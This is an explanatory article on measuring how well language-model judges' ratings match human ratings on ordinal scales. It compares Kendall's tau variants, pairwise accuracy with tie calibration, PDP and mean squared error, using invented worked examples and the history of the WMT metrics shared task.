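# Kendall's tau and mean squared error for comparing model ratings with human ratings on ordinal scales

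## What is being compared: ordinal ratings from people and models

Researchers now use two statistics, Kendall's tau and mean squared error (MSE), to compare language models' ratings of essays, summaries or chatbot answers with people's ratings of the same items. Kendall's tau measures how closely the model's ordering of the items matches people's, while MSE measures how far apart their ratings are. A model can do very well on one and badly on the other, so a good result on just one is limited evidence that the model rates items as people do.

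### Judges, rubrics and the human reference

In the practice called LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM), the judge, reads an item and returns a rating. People use model judges mainly to save money. Rating a summary or an open-ended conversation takes some understanding of the text, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) point out in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that such ratings are expensive to collect from people at scale. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the wording a text shares with a reference text, capture the quality of a summary or conversation poorly.

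Model ratings help only if they resemble the ones people would give, and they may not always do so. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier audits in which judges' scores were influenced by a text's style and by whether the judge had written it, and in which judges gave the same input different scores on different runs. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite Yang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of text-generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of the studies with a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

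Both the judge and the people need instructions, and these usually include a rubric: a list of the rating levels with a description of each. Haldar and colleagues wrote one for the factual consistency of news summaries. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, reproduce another, for the complexity of short stories, as an example of vague guidance. In paraphrase, the two read:

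| Level | Consistency of a summary with its article | Complexity of a short story |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The article supports every claim | Elaborate and highly complex from start to finish |
| 4 | Nearly every claim has support; at most one small imprecision | Mostly complex, with a few shallow areas |
| 3 | Most claims have support, but there is one clear distortion or unsupported claim | Some complexity, but certain areas lack depth |
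| 2 | Several claims are distorted or lack support | Fairly simple, with few elaborate elements |
| 1 | Invented facts throughout, or claims that contradict the article | Very simple, with nothing elaborate |

Raters can count something under the consistency rubric, but under the complexity rubric they have to decide how much "some" is. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how this can affect ratings with one story whose human rating was 2. Under the original rubric, a Claude model gave it 1 and a DeepSeek model gave it 3. After the researchers rewrote the instructions and the rubric in more detail, both models gave it 2. This is only one story, picked as an illustration, but it suggests that a poor match with human ratings may come from the wording of the levels as well as from the model.

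Rating scales also vary. In *MAASAI*, Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues (2026) had a model use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate answers from an AI assistant for astronomers. Their rubric fully describes scores of 0, 3 and 5 for each criterion and leaves 1, 2 and 4 for cases in between.

A judge's rating is usually a whole number, but it may have been rounded from an average. Haldar and colleagues took the probabilities that the model assigned to the five answers "1" to "5", used them as weights to average the ratings, and rounded the result. If a model assigns 60% to 4 and 40% to 3, the average is 3.6 and the rounded rating is 4. A comparison with human ratings can use either the average or the rounded rating, and whoever publishes it should state which.

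Researchers score the judge against a human reference, which is either a single human rating or the mean or median of several. Papers also call it the ground truth or the gold standard, although people often disagree about the same item. SummEval, a public set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that Haldar and colleagues use, has ratings from three experts for every summary. One summary garbles a football story and names the wrong player as the substitute. The experts gave it 4, 2 and 3 for fluency, and 2, 1 and 1 for coherence. Haldar and colleagues take the median, so the human reference is 3 for fluency and 1 for coherence. The mean would also be 3 for fluency, but it would be 1.33 for coherence, which no rater could have chosen.

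Either choice can be reasonable. Riggi and colleagues use the median of the astronomers' ratings to compare orderings, and the mean to calculate how far the judge's scores lie above or below the human ones.

### What the numbers on an ordinal scale support

An ordinal scale is a set of ordered rating levels with no guarantee of equal spacing between them. It is one of four types of scale that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens described in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names. An ordinal scale adds order, an interval scale adds equal spacing, as with degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, as with length.

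Stevens classified scales by which changes of numbering preserve their information. For an ordinal scale, any renumbering that keeps the order preserves it. The five levels of a rubric could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or 10, 20, 21, 50 and 90, and a rating would still convey the same information.

Kendall's tau uses only operations that such a renumbering does not affect. These operations include checking which of two items has the higher rating or whether they tie, sorting the items, finding the median level, and counting how many pairs of items the judge and the people put in the same order.

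Subtracting one rating from another assumes that the levels are evenly spaced as well as ordered, so that the gap between 5 and 4 is the same size as the gap between 3 and 2. MSE relies on this assumption because it subtracts ratings and squares the difference. A miss of two levels therefore counts four times as much as a miss of one, anywhere on the scale. The ordinary mean also depends on the spacing.

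Larroulet Philippi (2021) observes in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* that we know the steps are equal for temperature in Celsius, but not for "strongly agree", "agree" and "neutral". The consistency rubric above also gives some reason to doubt the assumption of equal steps. A summary drops from 5 to 4 for one small imprecision, but from 4 to 3 for a clear factual error. A newspaper editor might well think the second drop is much larger.

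Stevens objected to computing means and standard deviations from rank order alone, calling it "of questionable propriety" in a later passage that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes. Statisticians have not generally accepted this objection, and many behavioural researchers average such ratings anyway because they think the steps, even if unequal, are probably similar in size. That is plausible for many rubrics, but it remains a guess unless someone has tested it. Riggi and colleagues take a middle course that seems sensible. They compute differences between scores and read them as descriptions of the scores, without treating them as measurements on a continuous scale.

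### Agreement in order and agreement in value

A comparison between a judge and people can therefore test whether the judge orders the items as people do (agreement in order) and whether it gives them the same numbers (agreement in value).

If a judge's ratings match the human ratings exactly, their order matches too. But the order can also match when the values don't. Riggi and colleagues give the simplest example, a judge that orders the items perfectly but always scores them one point lower than the humans do. When agreement is imperfect, neither kind guarantees the other. For example, if most human ratings fall on two or three neighbouring levels, a judge can stay within one level of every human rating and still order the items very differently.

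*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares a judge's scores with human ratings from 1 to 5, and finds that the scores followed the broad direction of the human ratings but differed in size. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers only five models and even its strongest correlations for accuracy and nuance were not statistically significant.

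Whether the order of the ratings or their values matter depends on how the ratings are used. The order is enough to pick the best of several drafts. But if someone publishes every answer rated 4 or higher, the values matter too, because a model that rates answers one point too low will reject some that people would have accepted.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Correlation* that people rating on an ordinal scale choose a level for each item separately, rather than trying to rank the items against each other. With 100 items and five levels, at least 20 items must share a level, and the ratings give no order within that group. Two items with the same rating form a tie, and ties make the order on a short scale much coarser than a full ranking. A measure of order therefore has to handle many tied pairs, while a measure of value has to assume a spacing between levels that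 nobody has established.

Both kinds of measure are in current use, often in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues report Kendall's tau and MSE together with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares variation between items with variation between raters. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, together with an ICC and a weighted kappa, another agreement coefficient. Other papers use only one kind. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses Kendall's tau to compare rankings of models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use the average size of the judge's errors, and *RECITE* (2026) uses quadratic weighted kappa, which gives disproportionately more weight to larger differences.

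### Ten items and three judges

In an invented example, people have rated ten items from 1 to 5, and three judges have rated the same ten.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
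| Judge C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The human ratings bunch towards the top, and half of them are 4.

Judge A rates every item exactly one point lower than people do, but it ranks the items in the same order, with the same ties.

Judge B gives every item a 4. Because 4 is also the most common human rating, Judge B matches people on five of the ten items without distinguishing between any of them. Agreement can be even higher on real data. In SummEval, the median expert rating for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would agree with the experts 86% of the time, as Haldar and colleagues point out.

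Judge C is noisy. It matches the human rating on five items and is off by one level on the other five, too high on three and too low on two. These errors nearly cancel, so its mean rating is 3.9, against a human mean of 3.8. They also disturb the order, because Judge C rates item 3 above item 5 and people rate item 5 higher.

| | tau-b (higher is better) | MSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.00 | 1.0 |
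| Judge B | undefined | 0.8 |
| Judge C | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Judge A has a tau-b of 1, the best possible score, because it orders all ten items exactly as people do. Judge C's tau-b is noticeably lower. Judge B has no tau-b because it gives every item the same rating, which makes the formula divide by zero. Judge C does best on MSE, where 0 would mean identical ratings, followed by Judge B and then Judge A.

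The tau-b values depend only on the order of the levels, while the MSE values also depend on treating the steps between them as equal. If the step from 4 to 5 were twice as wide as the others, the levels would sit at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every tau-b value would stay the same, but the MSE would rise to 1.6 for Judge A, 1.4 for Judge B and 1.1 for Judge C. Judge C's error, which was half of Judge A's, would then be more than two thirds of it. These three judges rank in the same order under any spacing, but some others would not. For example, if one judge's only miss is a 3 where people gave 2, and another's only miss is a 5 where people gave 4, the two tie on MSE only if those two steps are the same size.

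## Computing Kendall's tau when many ratings are tied

Kendall's tau is calculated from counts of pairs, but on a five-level scale many pairs are tied, and statisticians have proposed several ways to handle ties. In the invented example, just over half of Judge C's pairs involve a tie, and its tau ranges from 0.40 to 0.82 depending on the version of the coefficient.

### Counting the pairs

Ten items make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). A pair is concordant if the judge and the humans put the two items in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Items 1 and 4 are concordant, because the humans gave them 2 and 4 and Judge C gave them 3 and 4. Items 3 and 5 are discordant, because Judge C reverses the humans' order. A pair is neither concordant nor discordant if the judge or the humans gave both items the same rating.

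It is possible to go through 45 pairs by hand, but a cross-table is quicker and works for any number of items. Each cell holds the number of items with that combination of ratings:

| | Judge C: 3 | Judge C: 4 | Judge C: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Human 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Human 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To count the concordant pairs, we multiply the count in each cell by the number of items that are both further down and further right, then add the results. The top left cell holds one item, and seven items lie below and to the right of it, so it contributes 7 pairs. The remaining cells contribute 6, 2, 2 and 3, which makes 20 in total. We count the discordant pairs the same way, using the items further down and further left. There are two discordant pairs: items 3 and 5, and items 7 and 10.

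The tied pairs can be counted from the row and column totals. The rows hold 1, 2, 5 and 2 items, and a row of five items contains 10 pairs, so people tied 0 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 pairs. The columns hold 3, 5 and 2 items, so Judge C tied 3 + 10 + 1 = 14. People and the judge both tied the 3 pairs in the one cell with three items, which leaves 9 pairs that only people tied and 11 that only the judge tied.

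| Kind of pair | Symbol | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | P | 33 | 0 | 20 |
| Discordant | Q | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tie in the human ratings only | H | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tie in the judge's ratings only | J | 0 | 33 | 11 |
| Tie in both | T | 12 | 12 | 3 |

### Choosing a denominator

All the common coefficients have the same numerator, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, and differ only in the denominator. For Judge C, the numerator is 20 − 2 = 18. In the formula for tau-c, n is the number of items. To get k, count the different levels used in each of the two sets of ratings and take the smaller count.

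| Coefficient | Denominator | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | P + Q + H + J + T | 0.73 | 0 | 18 / 45 = 0.40 |
| tau-b | √((P + Q + H)(P + Q + J)) | 1.00 | undefined | 18 / √(31 × 33) = 0.56 |
| tau-c | n²(k − 1) / 2k | 0.88 | undefined | 18 / 33.3 = 0.54 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | P + Q | 1.00 | undefined | 18 / 22 = 0.82 |
| Somers' D, judge given humans | P + Q + J | 1.00 | 0 | 18 / 33 = 0.55 |

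Tau-a, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, divides the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs by the total number of pairs. This makes it easy to interpret. For Judge C, 44% of pairs are concordant and 4% are discordant, so tau-a is 0.40. But tied pairs count in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator, even when the judge and the humans agree that the two items are equally good. As a result, Judge A gets only 0.73 despite putting everything in exactly the human order. Tau-a therefore suits ratings with few ties, but ratings from 1 to 5 almost always have many.

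Gamma leaves out every tied pair. This is reasonable if a tie only means that the rater had no opinion, but it gives far too high a score to a judge that rates most items the same. Suppose Judge B had given item 1 a 3 and every other item a 4. Nine pairs would be concordant and none discordant, so gamma would be 1, even though the judge separated only one item from the rest.

Somers' D leaves out the pairs that people tied but keeps those that only the judge tied, so the judge loses credit for failing to separate items that people separated. This suits a comparison in which the human rating is the reference. Anyone reporting Somers' D has to state which ratings are the reference, because using the judge's ratings instead changes the denominator to P + Q + H and Judge C's result from 0.55 to 0.58.

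Tau-b, which Kendall added in 1945, is the geometric mean of those two values of Somers' D. It ignores pairs that both sides tied, but pairs that only one side tied still lower the result. To reach 1, a judge must tie exactly the pairs that people tied and order all the others as people did. This requirement is sensible, but a judge that makes few distinctions can still score surprisingly well. The altered Judge B, with its single 3, has a tau-b of 0.52, almost as high as Judge C's.

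Alan Stuart's tau-c (1953) divides P − Q by the largest value it could take if the items were spread evenly over k levels. It is meant for cases where the two sides use different numbers of levels, such as when a judge answers only "pass" or "fail". The denominator depends on the number of levels in use but not on how many items are at each level. Since half of the human ratings in the example are 4, even Judge A reaches only 0.88. Judge C uses three levels, so k is 3, but entering the rubric's five levels instead would give 0.45.

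### What software returns, and what tau leaves out

Most people who run a comparison get tau-b by default. The `kendalltau` function in Python's SciPy library returns tau-b unless the user asks for tau-c. R's `cor` function also adjusts for ties as tau-b does, and Stata prints both tau-a and tau-b. A paper that only mentions "Kendall's tau" may have used another version, so publishing the five counts is worthwhile because readers can calculate any version from them.

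For Judge B, tau-b is 0 / √(0 × 33), so SciPy returns "nan" (not a number). The same happens to every judge, even a perfect one, if people give all the items the same rating. Tau-a and Somers' D are both 0 for Judge B. Replacing the missing tau-b with 0 would be defensible here, since Judge B's ratings contain no information about the order. It would be unfair if people had also tied all the items, because the judge would then have agreed with them completely.

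All these coefficients depend only on order, so Judge A's constant offset does not lower them. A judge that gave 1, 2, 3 and 5 where the humans gave 2, 3, 4 and 5 would also have a tau-b of 1. Tau therefore does not show whether a judge is too harsh, too lenient or too reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

### Fifteen years of ties in translation

Researchers in machine translation have had longer than most to find out how much the treatment of ties matters. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition, or shared task, for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. The metrics take the place of the judge, and the organisers measure how well their scores match human ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list the versions of Kendall's tau that the organisers used for individual translations from 2010 to 2022. Judge C's results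 under the same formulas show how little they have in common:

| Years | Formula | Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 and 2017–2020 | (P − Q − J) / (P + Q + J) | 0.21 |
| 2013 | (P − Q) / (P + Q), which is gamma | 0.82 |
| 2014–2016 | (P − Q) / (P + Q + J), which is Somers' D | 0.55 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | 0.56 |

The 2010 formula is the only one here with a different numerator. It counts a tie by the metric as putting the two translations in the wrong order, so a metric can improve its result by guessing. If Judge C broke its 11 unshared ties at random, about half would become concordant, and its expected result would rise from 0.21 to 0.55. On real data, Deutsch and colleagues randomly broke the ties of MaTESe, a metric that looks for errors in a translation, and its result rose from −0.46 to about 0.15.

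This matters because ties are common. In the 2022 data for three language pairs, the human scores were tied for between 42% and 53% of the pairs of translations, compared with 27% in the invented example. The scores came from expert translators who marked the errors in each translation, and most ties were between two translations with no errors. Such ties should become more common as translation systems improve. Metrics based on language models also produce many ties. GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70% of the English–German pairs, while COMET-22, a metric trained to predict human scores as decimals, tied about 1%.

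Many human ties are informative, since two perfect translations are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues use a six-item example to show that existing coefficients give a metric little or no credit for predicting these ties. The human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets all six tied pairs right and reverses only the last two items. Metric 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it predicts no ties.

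| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs right, counting ties (of 15) | 14 | 9 |
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| tau-c | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| gamma | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Metric 1 makes one mistake and Metric 2 makes six, but their tau-b values are nearly equal, and Metric 2 scores higher on the other coefficients. *Ties Matter* omits the usual factor of 2 from the tau-c formula, so it gives 0.29 and 0.38, half the values here. Without that factor, tau-c cannot exceed 0.5. The omission does not affect the argument, because Metric 2 has the higher tau-c either way.

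Undefined values cause another problem when researchers calculate tau separately for groups of items and average the results. The translation organisers usually grouped the translations of the same source sentence. If a metric gave all the translations in a group the same score, tau-b was undefined and the group dropped out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues sorted the decimal scores of a strong metric, Metric-X, into equal-width buckets. With few buckets, all the translations of some sentences landed in the same one. These tended to be the hard sentences, whose translations were of similar quality, so dropping them raised the average by a large margin, even though the bucketed scores contained less information than the originals.

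Something similar had already affected the published ranking. On English–German, MaTESe's average tau-b was 0.281 over 773 sentences, and Metric-X's was 0.270 over 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 sentences, Metric-X was ahead with 0.296. A judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give every item in a small group the same score, so anyone who averages tau over groups should report how many groups were left out.

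### Giving credit for correct ties

Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the judge gets right. A pair counts as right if it is concordant or if it is tied in both the judge's and the human ratings, so the formula is (P + T) / (P + Q + H + J + T).

Judge A gets all 45 pairs right and scores 1.00. Judge C gets 20 + 3 = 23 right and scores 0.51. Judge B gets only the 12 human ties right and scores 0.27. Every judge gets a defined score, so no group can drop out of an average. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to explain to someone who has never heard of a correlation.

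Judge C's accuracy is 65% on the pairs it puts in order (20 of 31), but only 21% on the pairs it ties (3 of 14), where it is right if people tied them too. It is thus much worse at recognising equally good items than at ordering unequal ones. COMET-22 showed the opposite pattern in the translation data, once small differences between its scores counted as ties.

Those ties have to come from somewhere, because a metric with decimal scores almost never produces an exact one. The same is true of a language model judge if its rating is a probability-weighted average such as 3.6 and nobody rounds it. Two items at 3.9 and 4.1 would count as ordered, and the judge would be wrong whenever people had given both a 4. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a procedure called tie calibration:

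1. Choose a threshold and treat any two scores that differ by no more than this as tied.
2. Calculate the pairwise accuracy.
3. Repeat with every difference that occurs between two scores, and keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

The best threshold for Judge C is 0, which leaves its ratings unchanged. If a difference of one level counted as a tie, only six pairs would still be ordered, and the number of correct pairs would fall from 23 to 16.

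In the 2022 English–German data, calibrated accuracy changed the ranking considerably. The GPT-4 version of GEMBA ranked 1st of 18 metrics under tau-b, 15th under the 2010 formula and 6th under calibrated accuracy. MaTESe ranked 2nd, 16th and 4th, in the same order. The new ranking avoids two distortions, the missing groups and the automatic penalty for ties, but Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no way to prove that it is fairer.

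Calibration has drawbacks, some of which matter especially on an ordinal scale. A single threshold only makes sense if a difference of 0.2 means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom, so the calculation depends on the spacing between scores, whereas tau without calibration uses only their order. The resulting ties may also fail to form a consistent order. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1, the first two items tie and the last two tie, but the first and last do not.

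The threshold comes from the same data that the researchers use to rank the metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues took it from the previous year's data instead, one metric's accuracy changed by about 2% in relative terms for English–German. For Chinese–English, the previous year's threshold did not transfer to the new data, probably because 23% of the pairs of human ratings were tied in one year and 41% in the other.

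It also sets a minimum accuracy, because a large enough threshold ties every pair, and the accuracy then equals the share of pairs that humans tied. In the 2022 English–German data, a metric that always gave the same score reached 0.534, while the best real metric reached only 0.605. REUSE, which ordered translations slightly worse than chance according to tau-b (−0.07), also got 0.534. An accuracy of 0.55 is therefore only meaningful when compared with that of a metric that always gives the same score.

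*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Perrella and colleagues as evidence that tie calibration is not reliable. One reason to suspect the procedure is that it can add ties to a judge's ratings but cannot break existing ones. Calibration can choose from hundreds of thresholds for a judge that gives decimal scores, but from at most five (0 to 4) for a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5. It therefore gives more help to judges that use decimals.

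Perrella and colleagues also built sentinel metrics to test such statistics. These metrics are designed to lack information that a good metric needs. One of them, sentinel-cand, scores the translation without the source text, so it can detect clumsy writing but cannot check whether the meaning is right. A sound statistic should rank it low. In the 2024 data for English–German, calibrated accuracy ranked it 6th of 26, just ahead of a version of GEMBA that did use the source text.

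The organisers nevertheless kept calibrated accuracy for 2025. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) explain that ranking-based measures assume the least about how the two sets of scores are distributed. They applied calibrated accuracy to individual translations and compared only translations of the same source text. To compare whole translation systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether the metric and the human scores give similar statistical confidence that one system is better than another.

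The results for individual translations were odd. Across the 14 language pairs with a reference translation, chrF scored 0.554. It only counts the short character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and Claude 4 scored 0.352, although both were near the top at comparing whole systems. Even sentinel-cand scored 0.494, higher than all 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers tested as judges.

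Lavie and colleagues mention possible causes, including harder and longer texts, and say the result needs more analysis. The treatment of ties may also have contributed. Most of the human scores that year came from a slider from 0 to 100. A second sentinel, which receives only the source text and so gives every translation of it the same score, reached 0.193. This suggests that only about a fifth of the human pairs were ties. A language model that favours a few round numbers would tie many pairs that people had scored differently, and calibration could not fix this.

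### How much a reversal matters

Like tau, pairwise accuracy still counts every reversed pair equally, however far apart the ratings are. If people rate two answers 4 and 5 and the judge rates them 5 and 4, that is one wrong pair, and so is the far more serious mistake of rating them 5 and 1 when people rate them 1 and 5. On a scale from 0 to 100 the effect can be extreme, because reversing 90 and 91 counts as much as reversing 10 and 90.

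DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, raise this objection to both measures. Deutsch had helped to devise pairwise accuracy two years earlier. Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), uses the size of the difference within each pair as well as its direction:

1. For each pair of translations of the same source text, subtract one human score from the other, and do the same with the metric's scores.
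2. Multiply the two differences, and add up the products for all the pairs from all the source texts.
3. Divide by the square root of (the sum of the squared human differences × the sum of the squared metric differences).

The result ranges from −1 to 1. Tau-b is the same calculation with every difference replaced by its sign (+1, 0 or −1). Each of the two reversals above therefore contributes −1 to the numerator in tau-b, whereas in PDP the small one contributes −1 and the large one −4 × 4 = −16.

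With only one group of items, PDP equals Pearson's correlation, the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For Judge C it is 38 / √(76 × 49), or 0.62, a little higher than Judge C's tau-b because the two pairs that Judge C reverses are only one level apart. Judge A gets 1.00 because the subtraction removes its constant offset. Judge B's result would again be undefined, and DiIanni and Deutsch set such cases to 0.

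PDP only differs from older uses of Pearson's correlation when there are several groups. One older approach calculates a correlation for each source text and averages the results, so each correlation depends on few translations. If all but one of them are perfect, a trivial error in the remaining one becomes an extreme outlier. Putting all the raw scores into a single correlation avoids this, but a metric can then score better by predicting which source texts are hard. In the 2024 English–German data, the sentinel metric whose only input is the source text came 13th of 26 under that approach, but joint last under PDP, which only compares translations of the same text.

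DiIanni and Deutsch also found that PDP ranked sentinel-cand 16th, while calibrated accuracy ranked it 6th. Another of their tests seems more persuasive because it does not depend on a view about where the sentinel should rank. Human experts had rated the 2023 translations two more times, and the researchers entered these new ratings as if they were metrics. For English–German, PDP ranked the two sets of human ratings 1st and 2nd, while calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th. If experts judge translations better than programs do, PDP's ranking is closer to the truth. The human ratings also did better under PDP for Chinese–English, but these results cover only two language pairs.

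A further test used an artificial metric for each type of translation error, which detected every error of that type and nothing else. Under PDP, the metrics for the errors that experts penalised most heavily tended to score highest (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for calibrated accuracy). Scores under calibrated accuracy depended more on how common the error was, so someone who cares about how often a judge makes small mistakes might prefer it. One would expect roughly these results from the formulas, so the test explains the difference between the measures better than it shows which is right.

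PDP was also more robust to random noise added to the scores, but it was more sensitive to a single extreme value, a familiar weakness of Pearson's correlation. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one outlier to a noisy set of scores raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while tau-b was 0.82. Outliers are much less of a danger on a scale from 1 to 5, where ratings can differ by at most four levels.

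Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hy-MT3* that the shared task switched its official measure for individual translations to PDP in 2026 but still uses soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. The human scores still run from 0 to 100, but raters now see three translations at once (WMT, 2026). This should make score differences between translations of the same source text more reliable, and PDP uses only those differences.

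Language models did far better this time. In the results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a PDP of 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.735, compared with 0.601 for chrF, although an older model, Llama 3.3, had only 0.510. We can't attribute the whole turnaround to the new statistic, because the models, the texts and how human scores were collected had also changed.

There is less reason to use PDP for ratings on a five-level rubric than for scores from 0 to 100. Reversals can only span one to four levels, and PDP, like MSE, depends on the spacing of the levels. If the step from 4 to 5 were twice as wide as the others, Judge C's PDP would drop from 0.62 to 0.57, while its tau-b would stay at 0.56.

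## Computing mean squared error and finding what causes it

Judge A gets a perfect tau-b even though it rates every item one point too low. Mean squared error (MSE) reflects this offset, but it also rises when a judge hardly varies its ratings or varies them in ways that don't match the human ratings. MSE alone therefore isn't enough to identify the cause of the error. The means and standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, together with their correlation, are.

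### From single errors to an average

The error on an item is the judge's rating minus the human reference. MSE is the average of the squared errors, and its square root (RMSE) expresses the result in levels instead of squared levels. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Bias is the average with signs kept, so it equals the judge's mean rating minus the human mean.

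| | Errors on items 1 to 10 | MSE | RMSE | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −1 on every item | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Judge B | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Judge C | 1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Judge B misses item 1 by two levels, and this one miss accounts for half of its MSE but only a third of its MAE. Whether a two-level miss really is four times as bad as a one-level miss depends on the use. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who proposed squaring errors, defended it as a matter of mathematical convenience, as Pandit and Schuller (2019) recount in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient...*

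Bias is worth reporting alongside any of the other three. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports MAE, RMSE and bias for exam marks, in addition to its main measure, quadratic weighted kappa. A reader can also use MAE and bias to work out how much of the error lies in each direction. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models rated 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the human reference was the mean of nine people's ratings. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, had an MAE of 27.71 and a bias of +23.04. Half the sum of these, 25.4, is the part of the MAE that comes from rating answers too high, and half the difference, 2.3, is the part from rating them too low. Overrating therefore accounts for about 92% of the model's absolute error. The same calculation gives 76% for the other model, Qwen2.5-7B.

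### Splitting MSE into three parts

*Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* (Kobayashi and Salam, 2000) splits MSE into three parts that add up to it exactly. The paper compares simulations with measurements, but the same algebra applies to model and human ratings. Here "spread" means the standard deviation, and r is Pearson's correlation between the two sets of ratings.

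1. The average of some squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. The average error is the bias, so MSE = bias² + the variance of the errors.
2. Each error is a difference between two ratings, and the variance of a difference is (judge spread)² + (human spread)² − 2 × r × (judge spread) × (human spread).
3. Subtracting 2 × (judge spread) × (human spread) from this expression and adding it back turns the first two terms into a square:

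MSE = bias² + (judge spread − human spread)² + 2 × (judge spread) × (human spread) × (1 − r)

The first part is a constant offset, the second is a mismatch in how widely the ratings vary, and the third is a failure to vary with the human ratings. The standard deviations have to use n as the divisor. Many programs use n − 1 by default, and then the parts don't add up to the MSE.

The human spread in the example is 0.87.

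| | Judge spread | r | Bias part | Spread part | Correlation part | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 0 | undefined | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Judge C | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Judge A's error is all bias, so adding one point to each of its ratings would remove it. Nearly all of Judge B's error comes from missing spread. Its correlation is undefined, but the third part is still 0 because the formula multiplies the correlation term by a spread of 0. Judge C has almost the right mean and nearly enough spread, and its error comes from giving high and low ratings to the wrong items. Shifting all its ratings by a constant wouldn't help much, since subtracting its bias of 0.1 only lowers the MSE to 0.49.

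Removing the spread part can increase the MSE. Judge C's ratings vary less than people's, and stretching them around their mean until the spreads match would remove the 0.03. But it would add 0.11 to the correlation part, because stretching also magnifies deviations in the wrong direction, and the MSE would rise to 0.58. For a given correlation, MSE is lowest when the judge's spread equals r times the human spread. For Judge C that is 0.54, and its spread is already larger.

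### Comparing a judge with a constant

Whether an MSE of 0.8 is good depends on how much the human ratings vary. The constant baseline measures this variation as the MSE of a judge that gives every item the human mean, which is 3.8 here. This judge has no bias and its ratings have no spread, so its MSE equals the variance of the human ratings, 0.76. Any other constant rating increases the MSE by the square of its distance from 3.8. Judge B gives every item a 4, which is 0.2 from the mean, so its MSE is 0.04 higher, or 0.8.

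Judge A (1.0) and Judge B (0.8) are both worse than the baseline, while Judge C (0.5) is 34% better. This result is harsh on Judge A, which orders all ten items correctly, whereas the baseline rates every item 3.8 and so can't show which ones are good. But for someone who needs values close to the human ones and can't correct Judge A's offset, the baseline would be more accurate.

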